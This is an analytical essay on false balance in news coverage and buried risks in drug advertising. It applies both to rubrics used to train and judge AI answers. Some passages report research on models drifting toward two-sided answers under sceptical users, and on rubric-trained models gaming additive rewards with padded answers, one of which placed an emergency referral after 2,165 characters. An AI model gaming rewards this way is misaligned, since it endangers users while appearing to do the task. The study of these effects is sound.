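*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the best-known measurement of false balance. It randomly sampled 636 news stories on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans contribute to the warming.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
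|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both, with emphasis on doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Coverage shifted towards balance in 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources.

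Some people set out to exploit the norm of balance. In 1998 the *New York Times* reported that a group from oil companies, policy organisations and trade associations had drafted a plan to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. One proposed measure of success in the leaked plan was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A newsroom that always looks for a second side will tend to print one that somebody has paid to produce. An AI model rewarded for naming an opposing view could pick up manufactured arguments in the same way.

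Boykoff and Boykoff also examined newspaper coverage of government action. Of 367 relevant articles, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection is sound, because whether to make emissions cuts compulsory depends partly on how people weigh costs now against harms later. Equal attention to both kinds of policy may therefore have been fair.

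The figure of 52.65% also combines balanced articles from different years, such as 1990 and 2002. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did not report a "discernible" human influence on the climate until the mid-1990s, so some balanced articles from 1990 may have been closer to the evidence of their day than similar articles from 2002.

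*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the 2004 result, which writers still cite as if it described current coverage, holds for more recent articles. The sample was 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people classified each article independently, and 2,662 addressed the causes of climate change. Of these, 2,397 (about 90%) gave the consensus view that humans are the main cause, 150 (5.6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4.2%) denied or played down the human contribution.

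The fall from 52.65% to 5.6% somewhat exaggerates the change. McAllister and colleagues used different categories, included letters and editorials, and covered more newspapers, including the *Guardian* and its Sunday paper, which supplied about a fifth of the relevant articles. But the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which published most of the stories in the earlier period, are also in the later sample, where their falsely balanced shares were 6.9% and 3.9%. Differences in method therefore probably don't explain all of the drop.

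Progress was uneven. The worst year was 2010, just after hackers released climate scientists' emails, when 9.6% of articles were falsely balanced and 8.6% were dismissive. The best was 2015, when the figures were 1.1% and 2.7%. In Canada's *National Post*, only 70.8% of articles reflected the consensus, while 20% dismissed the human contribution and 9.2% gave both sides equal treatment. A criterion that penalised only false balance would miss the dismissive articles, which were the larger problem at that paper.

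McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that balanced coverage still dominates. They also warn that the argument has moved from denying the science to opposing particular policies, where it is harder to decide which views deserve equal treatment.

Counts of "balanced" articles can overstate how common false balance is in vaccine coverage. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) quotes a 2008 study by Christopher Clarke, which found that 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles on vaccines and autism between 1998 and 2006 were "balanced". But that category included articles that mentioned neither side's view, so the figures are an upper limit on the share that set the two views against each other. British articles with only one view were more likely to favour the link, which is worse than balancing the two views.

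### What readers conclude from two sides

These counts don't measure how the articles affect readers. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested this by randomly assigning 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against, one gave only claims for, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

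Dixon and Clarke also ran the experiment with 320 undergraduates and asked about their intentions. Those who read the balanced article were less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children. *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), a blog post on this work, notes that the balanced article left people less confident in vaccine safety than the article that only made the case for a link. One possible reason is that readers discount an obviously one-sided article, much as they find an advertiser more credible for admitting a fault. The students were reporting plans for children they did not yet have, so their answers are better evidence of what they believed than of whether they would vaccinate.

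A simple calculation shows how a careful reader could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a share p of experts hold one view and the rest hold the other. If a reporter picked two experts at random, the chance of getting one from each side would be

2p(1 − p).

Two experts picked at random will disagree 50% of the time when experts are evenly divided and about 6% of the time when 97% of them agree. A reader who thought both situations equally likely, and who took the two quoted experts for a random pair, would conclude from their disagreement that there was a 90% chance of an even split. But a reporter who follows the balance norm looks for one expert from each side regardless of how many experts each side has, so the pair gives no information about how experts divide. The reader is misled because they don't know how the reporter chose the pair.

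If that were the whole problem, telling readers the value of p would solve it. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested this in several experiments. Everyone saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue, and some people also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the experts agreed.

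The comments made the ratings less accurate even though everyone had the numbers. People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they did not. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that these readers were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Showing the counts as graphs did not solve the problem, according to The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows*. Koehler also studied perceptions of agreement among film critics, which suggests that the effect can occur without strong political loyalties.

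The loss can be expressed as a slope. Let a be the actual percentage of experts who agree, and let readers' average estimate be

estimate = c + ba.

Readers see the full difference between settled and open questions when b is 1 and none of it when b is 0. Imagine one issue on which 95% of experts agree and another on which 55% do. If readers shown the counts estimate 90% and 55%, b is 35/40, or about 0.9. If the comments lower the first estimate to 75% and don't change the second, b falls to 20/40, or 0.5. This invented example shows why a study that used only one issue could miss the problem. A fall in b makes readers worse at telling which questions are settled, whereas a fall in c would make them more doubtful about everything.

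Koehler measured beliefs about what experts think, not beliefs about the issues themselves. The two are related, but a reader might see that experts agree and still reject the experts' view.

### Weight-of-evidence statements

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence stating how strongly the evidence or expert opinion favours each side. A simple one might be "About 97% of climate scientists hold this view, and about 3% disagree." News organisations including the BBC have adopted the practice, according to *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*.

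Koehler's experiments are a severe test of weight-of-evidence statements, because no such statement can be more precise than a full count. In *We're easily confused about what experts really think*, an article from the University of Waterloo, Koehler concludes that this information is not enough to undo the distortion. The counts may still help, since every participant saw them and the experiments therefore don't show how readers would do without them.

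In work on climate change published in 2022, Imundo and Rapp examined both falsely balanced reports and weight-of-evidence statements. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) summarises the main finding that false balance can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus and make it harder for them to tell fact from fiction. The release is the university's own publicity, but the finding agrees with Dixon and Clarke's.

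Suppose a rubric has one criterion for presenting both sides and another for saying where the weight of evidence lies. An answer with two vivid, opposed quotations and an accurate percentage meets both, but Koehler's result suggests that it may still mislead readers. In Koehler's experiments, the people with the most accurate impression saw no quotations, and an answer modeled on what they saw would fail the first criterion.

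A response that omits the minority view does not help a user who has already heard that vaccines cause autism and wants to know why that is wrong. The response can instead report the claim and explain in the same passage why it is wrong. McAllister and colleagues describe research by Brüggemann and Engesser that found climate reporters moving in this direction, quoting contrarians in order to dismiss their position. O'Keefe's finding that two-sided messages work better when they rebut the objection also supports this approach. Koehler's experiments compared comments with no comments, so they do not show how readers respond to a comment followed by a rebuttal.

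The wording of the statement also matters. If it gives only the percentage of experts who agree, readers learn whom to trust but not why, and that percentage would have misled them when most experts doubted that bacteria cause ulcers. A statement like "Large studies have looked for this effect and not found it" describes the evidence and lets readers see what might change the conclusion, such as a better study. However, a judge can check a percentage more easily than a summary of the research.

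### Terzian's argument against balanced reporting

Terzian's paper answers a possible objection that readers are responsible for their own conclusions, since a balanced report contains no false statement. Its argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of other evidence or about how well people have judged it. For example, learning that two experts disagree about a painting is higher-order evidence about its authenticity, while the paint itself is direct evidence.

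The argument has six steps:

1. When a respected news outlet gives someone a platform, it gives the audience a reason to think that the person and the view are credible.
2. When it presents two apparently credible people in disagreement, it gives the audience a reason to think the direct evidence does not settle the question.
3. Most of the audience cannot assess the direct evidence, and the outlet may be their main source of information about what experts think.
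4. A rational person adjusts their beliefs to the evidence they have, including higher-order evidence.
5. If the question is in fact settled, rational members of the audience may therefore have little choice but to conclude, wrongly, that it is open.
6. An outlet that could foresee this, and was free to present the subject differently, deserves blame for it.

Terzian applies this to a 2018 broadcast in which BBC Radio Cambridgeshire staged a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" between a supporter of the scientific view and a man known for denying it. At the time, 97% of scientists agreed that it was real. The question alone, even without the guests, implied that the matter was open. A debate would have been appropriate if the BBC had asked which measures governments should put first.

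The third step explains why a correction may not help. If the other guest had attacked the denier's credentials, listeners would still have known that the BBC thought the denier worth inviting. If the presenter had exposed him instead, the BBC would have undermined its own choice of guest and the audience's trust in a source they need.

Terzian also explains the inference using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker gives only as much information as the purpose requires. Quoting two contradictory claims seems to give too much, since both cannot be true, so listeners look for a reason. A natural guess is that the outlet considers the question undecided. The outlet may have had another purpose, such as showing how weak the denier's case was, but it could easily have predicted how listeners would take it. Terzian therefore considers such outlets reckless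 or negligent, which is less serious than deliberately misleading people.

In the fourth and fifth steps, Terzian describes people who reason well from misleading evidence. In Koehler's experiments, however, two comments misled participants even though they had a full count of expert opinion and so had no rational reason to adjust for the comments. False balance may therefore cause harm in more situations than Terzian's argument requires.

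The first step may be weaker for an AI model. A BBC invitation is rare and prestigious, whereas a model can easily mention any number of views, and a user who asked for both sides will not be surprised to get them. Users can also ask which side is right. But a user who asked a plain factual question and got two sides would have the same reason as a radio listener to wonder why and conclude that the question is open.

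### Who decides the weights

The main objection to proportionate treatment is that whoever decides the proportions may get them wrong. Specialists in 1983 would have given the bacterial explanation of ulcers very little weight. A reporter or an AI developer who enforced their judgement might have delayed a useful discovery. Equal treatment protects minority views against such errors.

But equal treatment is also a decision about weights, so it still requires judgement. Someone has to choose which disputes deserve two sides. Almost nobody demands balance on whether the Earth is flat, though Terzian quotes the BBC's director of editorial policy as saying in 2022 that even people who believe in a flat Earth should expect appropriate representation of their views. Someone must also pick the two sides from what may be five or six.

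It is possible to estimate how unreliable a judgement must be before equal treatment becomes the safer choice. Suppose the evidence makes a claim true with probability p, and an answer conveys a probability r. A standard way to score forecasts, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. On average, conveying r instead of p adds a penalty of

(r − p)².

If p = 0.97, an answer that makes the question look even, with r = 0.5, has a penalty of 0.47² = 0.22. An answer that conveys 0.8 is also wrong, but its penalty is only 0.03. An answer that gets the weights backwards, with r = 0.03, has a penalty of 0.94² = 0.88, four times that of the even answer. A writer who otherwise gets the weight exactly right should therefore treat the two sides equally only if they would reverse them more than a quarter of the time. The ratio, and so the threshold, is the same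 for every p except 0.5.

A competent writer or a capable model is very unlikely to be that unreliable on settled questions, but quite possibly is on new or technical ones, which makes a cautious answer easier to justify there. The score is limited because it treats errors of the same size as equally harmful. A wrongly dismissed discovery may do more or less lasting harm than a wrongly encouraged doubt, depending on the subject.

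Terzian's argument doesn't help with these uncertain cases, because Terzian assumes that the question is already settled and that the outlet is in a position to know it. Terzian gives a reason not to stage a debate about whether the climate is changing, but no method for deciding when a question has become settled.

### Whether language models retreat to false balance

A model trained to please users might soften a scientific conclusion when the user seems to doubt it. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, either asked about an established fact or presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon worded each question five ways and added a cue that the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The models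 produced 135,000 answers.

A model judge scored the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed close to zero however sceptical the user was. Because this scale was too coarse to detect small changes, Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable. On climate questions, Llama's rate of assertive phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Its rates of hedging and two-sided phrases did not change detectably. Qwen became moderately more assertive, and Mistral hardly changed.

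Doubt from the user made Llama more definite. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and found the answer to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of cases, more than chance would explain but far from uniform. A user who merely expressed concern had almost no effect on any of the models, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism and not to emotion in general.

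The result did not hold in every case. When sceptical users put forward myths about vaccines, Llama used slightly fewer assertive phrases (down 0.050), though it had used more with climate myths (up 0.133). In five-turn conversations where scepticism about climate change grew, Llama became less firm about established facts and firmer in rejecting myths. These changes nearly cancelled in the average, so reporting only the average would have hidden both. Cheon bases this part on a modest number of questions and treats it as a demonstration, not a precise estimate.

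Cheon also examined the models' internal activity to find out whether Mistral's answers stayed steady despite the user's doubts or because the model barely represented them. A simple classifier using internal activity could distinguish neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. This suggests that Mistral represented the doubt poorly. Its answers did begin to change when the pressure continued for five turns. A test of whether Llama's internal activity causes its behaviour was inconclusive.

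These findings are encouraging but provide only limited evidence about balance rubrics. The models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Counting phrases cannot detect false balance created by an answer's structure, such as giving each side one confident paragraph. Most importantly, Cheon tested pressure from users, not training that rewards two-sided answers. A model could keep its position when a sceptic challenges it and still learn to add an opposing view to every answer because a criterion rewards it.

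Cheon says that no one had systematically measured false balance across several models. To find out whether a rubric causes it, researchers would need to ask a model the same settled questions before and after training on that rubric, then ask readers of the answers how much they think experts agree. Including some open questions would show whether the model had become worse at separating them from settled ones, an ability represented by the slope b in the earlier calculation.

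### What developers tell their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance that rejects equal treatment as a general rule. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give users the context to judge how credible each view is. They distinguished moral questions on which people around the world disagree from those with near-universal agreement, such as whether slavery is wrong, and told models to answer the latter plainly.

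Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and, by default, restraint in offering opinions on divisive political issues. But it says this does not excuse false balance, and that where the evidence is clear, the model should generally say so, even when some people won't welcome it.

Both documents separate facts from values, as the death penalty case requires, and Anthropic's wording would rule out a two-sided answer on vaccines and autism. They are less helpful when the evidence moderately favours one side, as it does in many medical questions. Shortening the guidance to a criterion could also lose much of its meaning, as with the older rules on balance. If a rubric designer reduced it to "acknowledges other views", the judge would give credit for the answer the guidance forbids.

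## Buried risks

A buried risk is a specific, true warning that ordinary readers miss or discount, such as the "prior peptic ulceration" in the middle of a paragraph on dosage. A judge can catch an omission by looking for the warning, and a boilerplate caveat by applying the substitution test. A buried risk passes both checks, but the user may still not learn of the danger.

For the warning to work, the user has to reach it, recognise that it applies to them and give it enough weight. Let f be the chance that the user reaches it, u the chance that a user who reaches it recognises it, and w the chance that a user who recognises it weighs it properly. The warning then works with probability

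f × u × w.

With invented values of 70%, 60% and 70%, that is only 29%, although no single step looks hopeless.

| How the answer buries the risk | Ulcer example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | The warning follows 400 words on how the medicine works | The user stops reading before it |
| Small or fast presentation | The warning is in a footnote, or a voice assistant rushes through it | The user cannot take it in |
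| Vague or technical words | "Risk may be somewhat elevated", where the answer could say 36 serious bleeds per 1,000 people and not 20 | The user cannot tell how large the risk is |
| A place among trivial risks | Bleeding comes between nausea and dry mouth in a list | The user takes it for another nuisance |

### How much fine print people read

Online contracts provide some of the clearest measurements of how often people read out-of-the-way text. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

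The researchers were testing the informed-minority hypothesis, the idea that sellers in a competitive market should offer everyone fair terms if a few buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones. That is hard to believe when so few buyers read them. The idea would help even less with AI answers, because a model writes each answer for one user. If that user misses the ulcer warning, no one else will be reading the same text to catch it.

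Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join an invented social network. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at an ordinary adult speed. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The terms said that the network would share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses. According to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, who may have had little reason to worry about a sign-up form.

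Making a document easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a licence agreement more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

Users have more reason to read an answer about a medicine they asked about than a software licence they didn't ask for, so these contract studies can't be used to estimate how often users miss a warning in an AI answer. They do show that people can have a fact in front of them, and even formally agree to it, without being aware of it.

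### Drug advertising as a test of a both-sides rule

For decades, American drug companies have been required to present a fair balance of risks and benefits in their advertisements. They have a strong financial reason to comply in whichever way loses the fewest sales, so their advertisements are the longest-running test available of a requirement to present both sides.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) explains that print drug advertisements had to include a brief summary of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. The FDA interpreted "effectiveness" to mean the condition the drug treats, so an advertisement could comply without saying how well the drug worked. In an earlier study of popular magazines, the same researchers found that only 13% of drug advertisements gave any data on benefits.

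Those that did give data usually presented it in a flattering form. One said that the cholesterol drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", meaning from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Side effects were always mentioned, but often in long lists with no order of importance.

An advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe as an add-on for depression, buried a common side effect in several ways. In the trials behind the drug's approval for depression, 25% of patients taking it developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on placebo. The advertisement listed akathisia with nausea, constipation, headache and dizziness, and described it as "an inner sense of restlessness". The only figure it gave for these effects was that they occurred in more than 10% of adults, so readers could not have worked out that the drug caused akathisia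 in about one patient in five. Schwartz and Woloshin stress that none of this broke federal regulations.

Doctors received a similar message. Both journal articles on the trials called the drug "well tolerated" in the conclusions of their abstracts.

Television and radio advertisements have no room for the full summary, so the FDA lets them give a "major statement" of the most important risks instead, if they also direct people to the rest, for example through a website or telephone number. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising* dates this option to 1969. Companies rarely used it until the FDA explained in 1997 how to meet its requirements.

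Congress tried to deal with rushed and distracting risk statements in 2007 by requiring the major statement to be clear, conspicuous and neutral. The FDA did not propose a rule until March 2010 and did not publish the final version until November 2023, as Ropes & Gray's *16 Years in the Making* (2023) recounts. Companies had until November 2024 to comply, according to the law firm AGG's summary, *I Can See Clearly Now*.

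The final rule requires advertisements to state the risks in understandable language, with no interfering sounds or images. The speaker's volume, articulation and pace must be at least as easy to follow as in the rest of the advertisement. Television advertisements must also show the risks as text while a voice reads them aloud, and the text must be large enough and stay on screen long enough to read.

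These standards directly address risk information presented too small or too fast. They do not require numbers, and they do not stop a company from reading out a serious risk between two trivial ones. AGG points out that they also apply only to the major statement, not to the whole advertisement.

Some advertisers avoid the major statement altogether. An advertisement that discusses a condition without naming a drug need not give the drug's risks. Just the Facts' *Quick Take*, a commentary by a historian of the drug industry who wants to end such advertising, describes how the telehealth company Ro uses this exception in a 25-second television spot for "GLP-1" weight-loss medicines that names no brand. The spot presents the medicines' speed, price and effect on weight, but viewers could easily miss the risk information, which is two lines of small type shown for about five seconds. An advertisement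 for the Wegovy pill, which did name the drug, ran for 90 seconds at the 2026 Super Bowl. Nearly half of it was speech about side effects, from which viewers had to pick out the important risks.

### Enforcement since September 2025

On September 9, 2025, President Trump directed the health department and the FDA to make drug advertising more transparent and accurate. The first measures included about 100 cease-and-desist letters, by Mondaq's count. Mondaq's *FDA Pushes For Broader Powers* reports that the FDA has since sent thousands of letters telling pharmaceutical and telehealth companies to remove misleading ads. Thirty of those letters went to telehealth companies over weight-loss products that pharmacies mix themselves.

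The FDA's letters about television advertisements in early 2026 were not mainly about buried risks. In a batch to three companies, summarised in Mondaq's *What To Watch* (2026), the FDA objected that one advertisement made injections look simpler than they are, and that slogans such as "Live Lighter" for Wegovy promised more than the evidence supported. It is easier for an official to check a slogan against trial results than to judge whether viewers gave a spoken risk enough weight.

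In its budget request for 2027, the FDA asked Congress for authority over any drug whose advertisement "lacks fair balance and creates a misleading impression" about the drug's approval, approved uses or benefits. An advertisement that buried a risk without overstating anything might not meet the second condition.

The FDA also plans to stop letting advertisers refer viewers elsewhere for the full list of risks. As of October 2026, the plan is an entry on the federal regulatory agenda, and the current rules still apply. Radio Ink's *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio* (2026) reports that the formal proposal is expected in December, followed by public comment and probably a year or more before any final decision. Legal observers expect companies to challenge a final rule under the First Amendment.

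Under the proposal, a broadcast advertisement would have to include every side effect and contraindication in the drug's approved labelling. For most drugs this would take several minutes. Mondaq reports that the health department and the FDA both acknowledge it would make the advertisements prohibitively long and expensive, so the rule might end most broadcast drug advertising. If companies kept advertising, viewers would hear about more risks but might not take the serious ones more seriously.

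### How minor risks dilute serious ones

The reason for doubt is the dilution effect, in which weak information makes people respond less to strong information beside it. The usual explanation is that people average what they read when they should add it up. If a reader rates two side effects 9 and 8 out of 10 for severity, the average is 8.5. Adding two effects rated 2 and 1 lowers the average to 5. The longer list describes a slightly worse drug, but a reader who averages will think the drug is milder.

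*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans on whether listing minor side effects alongside major ones changes how severe a drug's side effects seem. In each main experiment, some participants got a list of both major and minor side effects, and others got only the major ones. Everyone then rated the severity of the drug's side effects on a seven-point scale.

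| Drug and format | Major and minor effects | Major effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify, one-page table of benefits and harms | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta, text with risks between benefits | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (invented), short description | 5.52 | 5.85 |

The longer list produced the lower rating every time. In the Cymbalta experiment, the researchers cut only three seconds from a 78-second commercial, removing the mentions of nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The pooled effect size was d = 0.285, a little over a quarter of the typical spread between people.

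People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled more of the major side effects than people who heard only the major ones (3.18 on average, against 2.78), so inattention does not explain why they were less concerned. Recalling those effects seemed to matter less to them. Among people who heard only the major effects, each additional effect recalled was associated with a severity rating 0.48 points higher. Among those who also heard the minor effects, the increase was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. A test of recall alone would have favoured the commercial that left viewers less concerned.

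The wording of the question may also explain part of the effect, because someone asked how serious "the side effects" are might reasonably give an average. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in four of the experiments participants also rated the overall risk of using the drug lower after reading the longer list. In the Concerta experiment, they also considered the drug safer.

The real effect is much smaller than in the example with 8.5 and 5. The Xylopinol list had four major effects (memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts) and two minor ones (headache and dry mouth). If people averaged all six, the minor effects would need a severity of about 4.9 out of 7 to lower the rating from 5.85 to 5.52, which is implausible for dry mouth. If people would rate the minor effects at 2, then each counted for about a fifth as much as a major one, so readers apparently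 discount trivial risks, but not completely.

Evidence that dilution makes a drug more appealing is also weaker. The paper's summary reports this effect, but in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments the longer list did not directly change how attractive people found the drug. The researchers found an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowered perceived severity and people who perceived less severity liked the drug more. The second link is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person, and nobody in these experiments was choosing a medicine to take.

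Highlighting the major side effects removed the dilution. In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group saw all six side effects with the major ones in larger, bold red type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as when the minor effects were absent. Changing the order may not be enough, because in a separate test with 200 people, ratings were similar whether the minor effects came first (5.62) or last (5.72).

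### Why credit for each risk encourages dilution

A rubric that gives a point for each risk named adds up risks, while its reader may average them.

| Risks in the answer | Points | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious (9 and 8) | 2 | 8.5 |
| The same two and two minor (2 and 1) | 4 | 5 |

A response gains a point for every risk it adds, even one that lowers the list's average severity. Training would therefore favour longer lists even if the model had no tendency to play down danger.

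Weighting the criteria by severity does not remove the incentive to list minor risks such as dry mouth, because any positive weight gives the model a reason to mention them. With weights of 9, 8, 2 and 1, an answer that names only the two serious risks earns 17 of 20 points, or 0.85, and adding the two minor ones raises the score to 1.

Experiments on medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fit this account. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A separate check tested whether answers included only useful material, and this edit lowered the pass rate by 17 percentage points. Adding correct, substantive but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points and lowered the pass rate by 25 percentage points.

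There is a good argument for including minor risks, since a person who talks a lot at work may care about a dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar acknowledge a conflict between giving patients complete information and steering them by leaving some out. Their result with red type suggests that an answer can include every risk if it makes the serious ones stand out. A criterion that checks only whether each risk is present does not reward the model for making them stand out. Nobody in these experiments read an AI answer, so the size of the effect in a conversation is unknown.

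### An emergency referral after 2,165 characters

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a clear example of a warning that comes late. When a model the researchers had trained with additive scoring answered a real user's medical question, its advice to call 911, the US emergency number, first appeared after 2,165 characters. At six characters per word and 250 words a minute, a user would take nearly a minute and a half to reach it. A user who spent 51 seconds on the answer, as Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's participants did on the terms of service, would stop at around 1,300 characters.

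Another user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, about seven minutes of reading. Two physician-written criteria applied to this question. One required the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist, and warned against a referral so wordy or indirect that it "could distract the user from seeking care". The other required the answer either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to explain what to do in each likely situation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge model, graded the answer as meeting neither. It graded a 5,277-character answer from a model trained on grouped criteria as meeting both, so it was possible to meet both for this question.

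The second criterion shows that a long reply can hide the lack of a decision as well as a decision it contains. Fever is far more dangerous in a newborn than in an older child, so a useful reply would quickly ask the baby's age or say what to do at each age. The training penalised answers for length only above 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), and a reply of 10,890 characters would normally be well below that.

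The wording of the training criteria helps explain why position did not matter. The paper quotes four of the 32 criteria for a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and none of the four depends on where in the answer the information appears. Listing urgent warning signs was worth 10 points out of 233, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user had just said, was worth 8.

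The researchers also tested position more directly by adding the same material at the end of an answer or within it. In 35 medical answers where the two versions were close in length, the reward rose by 41.4 points when the material came at the end and by 40.3 when it was inside. In 108 science answers, the rises were 19.5 and 18.4. The samples were small, and the researchers selected them afterwards. They also added material instead of moving the key advice. Still, the results fit a judge that checks whether content is present anywhere in the text.

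The researchers chose the 911 and fever answers as individual examples to illustrate their argument, and a model judged the fever answer. They show that this kind of training can produce such answers, but not how often it does or whether any parent would have been slower to seek help.

### The buried-facts doctrine

Under the buried-facts doctrine in American securities law, a company whose documents contain every required fact can still mislead investors by presenting a fact in a way that hides it. A federal appeals court described the doctrine in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986) as covering both a fact hidden in a very long document and facts scattered so that a reasonable shareholder would not see how they fit together.

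Scattered facts are a danger in AI answers too. An answer might say in its second paragraph that a medicine can cause serious bleeding and in its ninth that stomach ulcers make bleeding more likely. Both sentences are plain and accurate, and a judge could find each one. But a user with a history of ulcers must connect them to learn that the medicine is unusually risky for them.

The court in the American Express case considered whether a boilerplate warning was specific enough, while courts applying the buried-facts doctrine consider whether a reasonable reader would grasp what the document discloses. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), holding that true facts do not cure a misleading statement beside them when only a financial analyst would notice the conflict.

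In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court had also warned that companies liable for leaving out minor facts might protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The court therefore required companies to disclose a fact only if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. A rubric with a criterion for every conceivable side effect has no such threshold.

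Courts do not treat every fact on a late page as buried, and the doctrine sets no maximum length or required position. A judge has to consider how a reasonable person would read the whole document, which is harder to turn into a yes-or-no criterion than checking for a particular sentence. The legal standard is also based on a shareholder who takes some care over a document about their money, and a worried parent skimming a reply on a phone may be less patient.

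### What a short table of numbers can do

Schwartz and Woloshin propose to fix drug advertisements with the Drug Facts Box, a one-page summary built around a table of what happens to people with and without the drug. The box for Abilify as an add-on treatment for depression replaces the advertisement's phrases with trial results.

| | Advertisement | Drug Facts Box |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "may help with unresolved symptoms" | Depression scores improved by 3 more points out of 60 than on placebo, and an extra 11% of patients had a clinically important response |
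| Akathisia | In a list with headache and dizziness | An extra 21% of patients had it |

When the researchers first proposed the box, the FDA doubted that consumers could understand the data. In a test with 203 people, 97% correctly read percentages from the benefit section. In another, 274 people used a full box, with nine rows and two columns of data, for a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. On average, they answered four out of five questions correctly.

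Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch then tested whether the box improved decisions, and published the results in 2009. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes one trial in which 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two types of heartburn drug. Some saw advertisements with a Drug Facts Box, and others saw standard ones with the usual brief summary. The drug names were invented but the data were real, according to Dartmouth Medicine. Of the people who saw the box, 68% chose the drug that worked better, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard advertisements.

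This improvement is much larger than any the reworded investment warnings achieved, although the tasks were different. The standard advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked, so the trial shows the value of supplying numbers in a readable table, but it does not separate the effect of the numbers from that of the layout. Nearly a third of those who saw the box still did not choose the better drug.

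Later trials suggest that some numbers need an explanation. The researchers asked 2,944 people to choose between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and one that had only lowered cholesterol. A short note on why the difference matters raised the share who chose the first drug from 59% to 71%. With another note, on how little is known about the safety of new drugs, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, up from 34%. A trial of the same size found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better, so the researchers dropped the frequencies.

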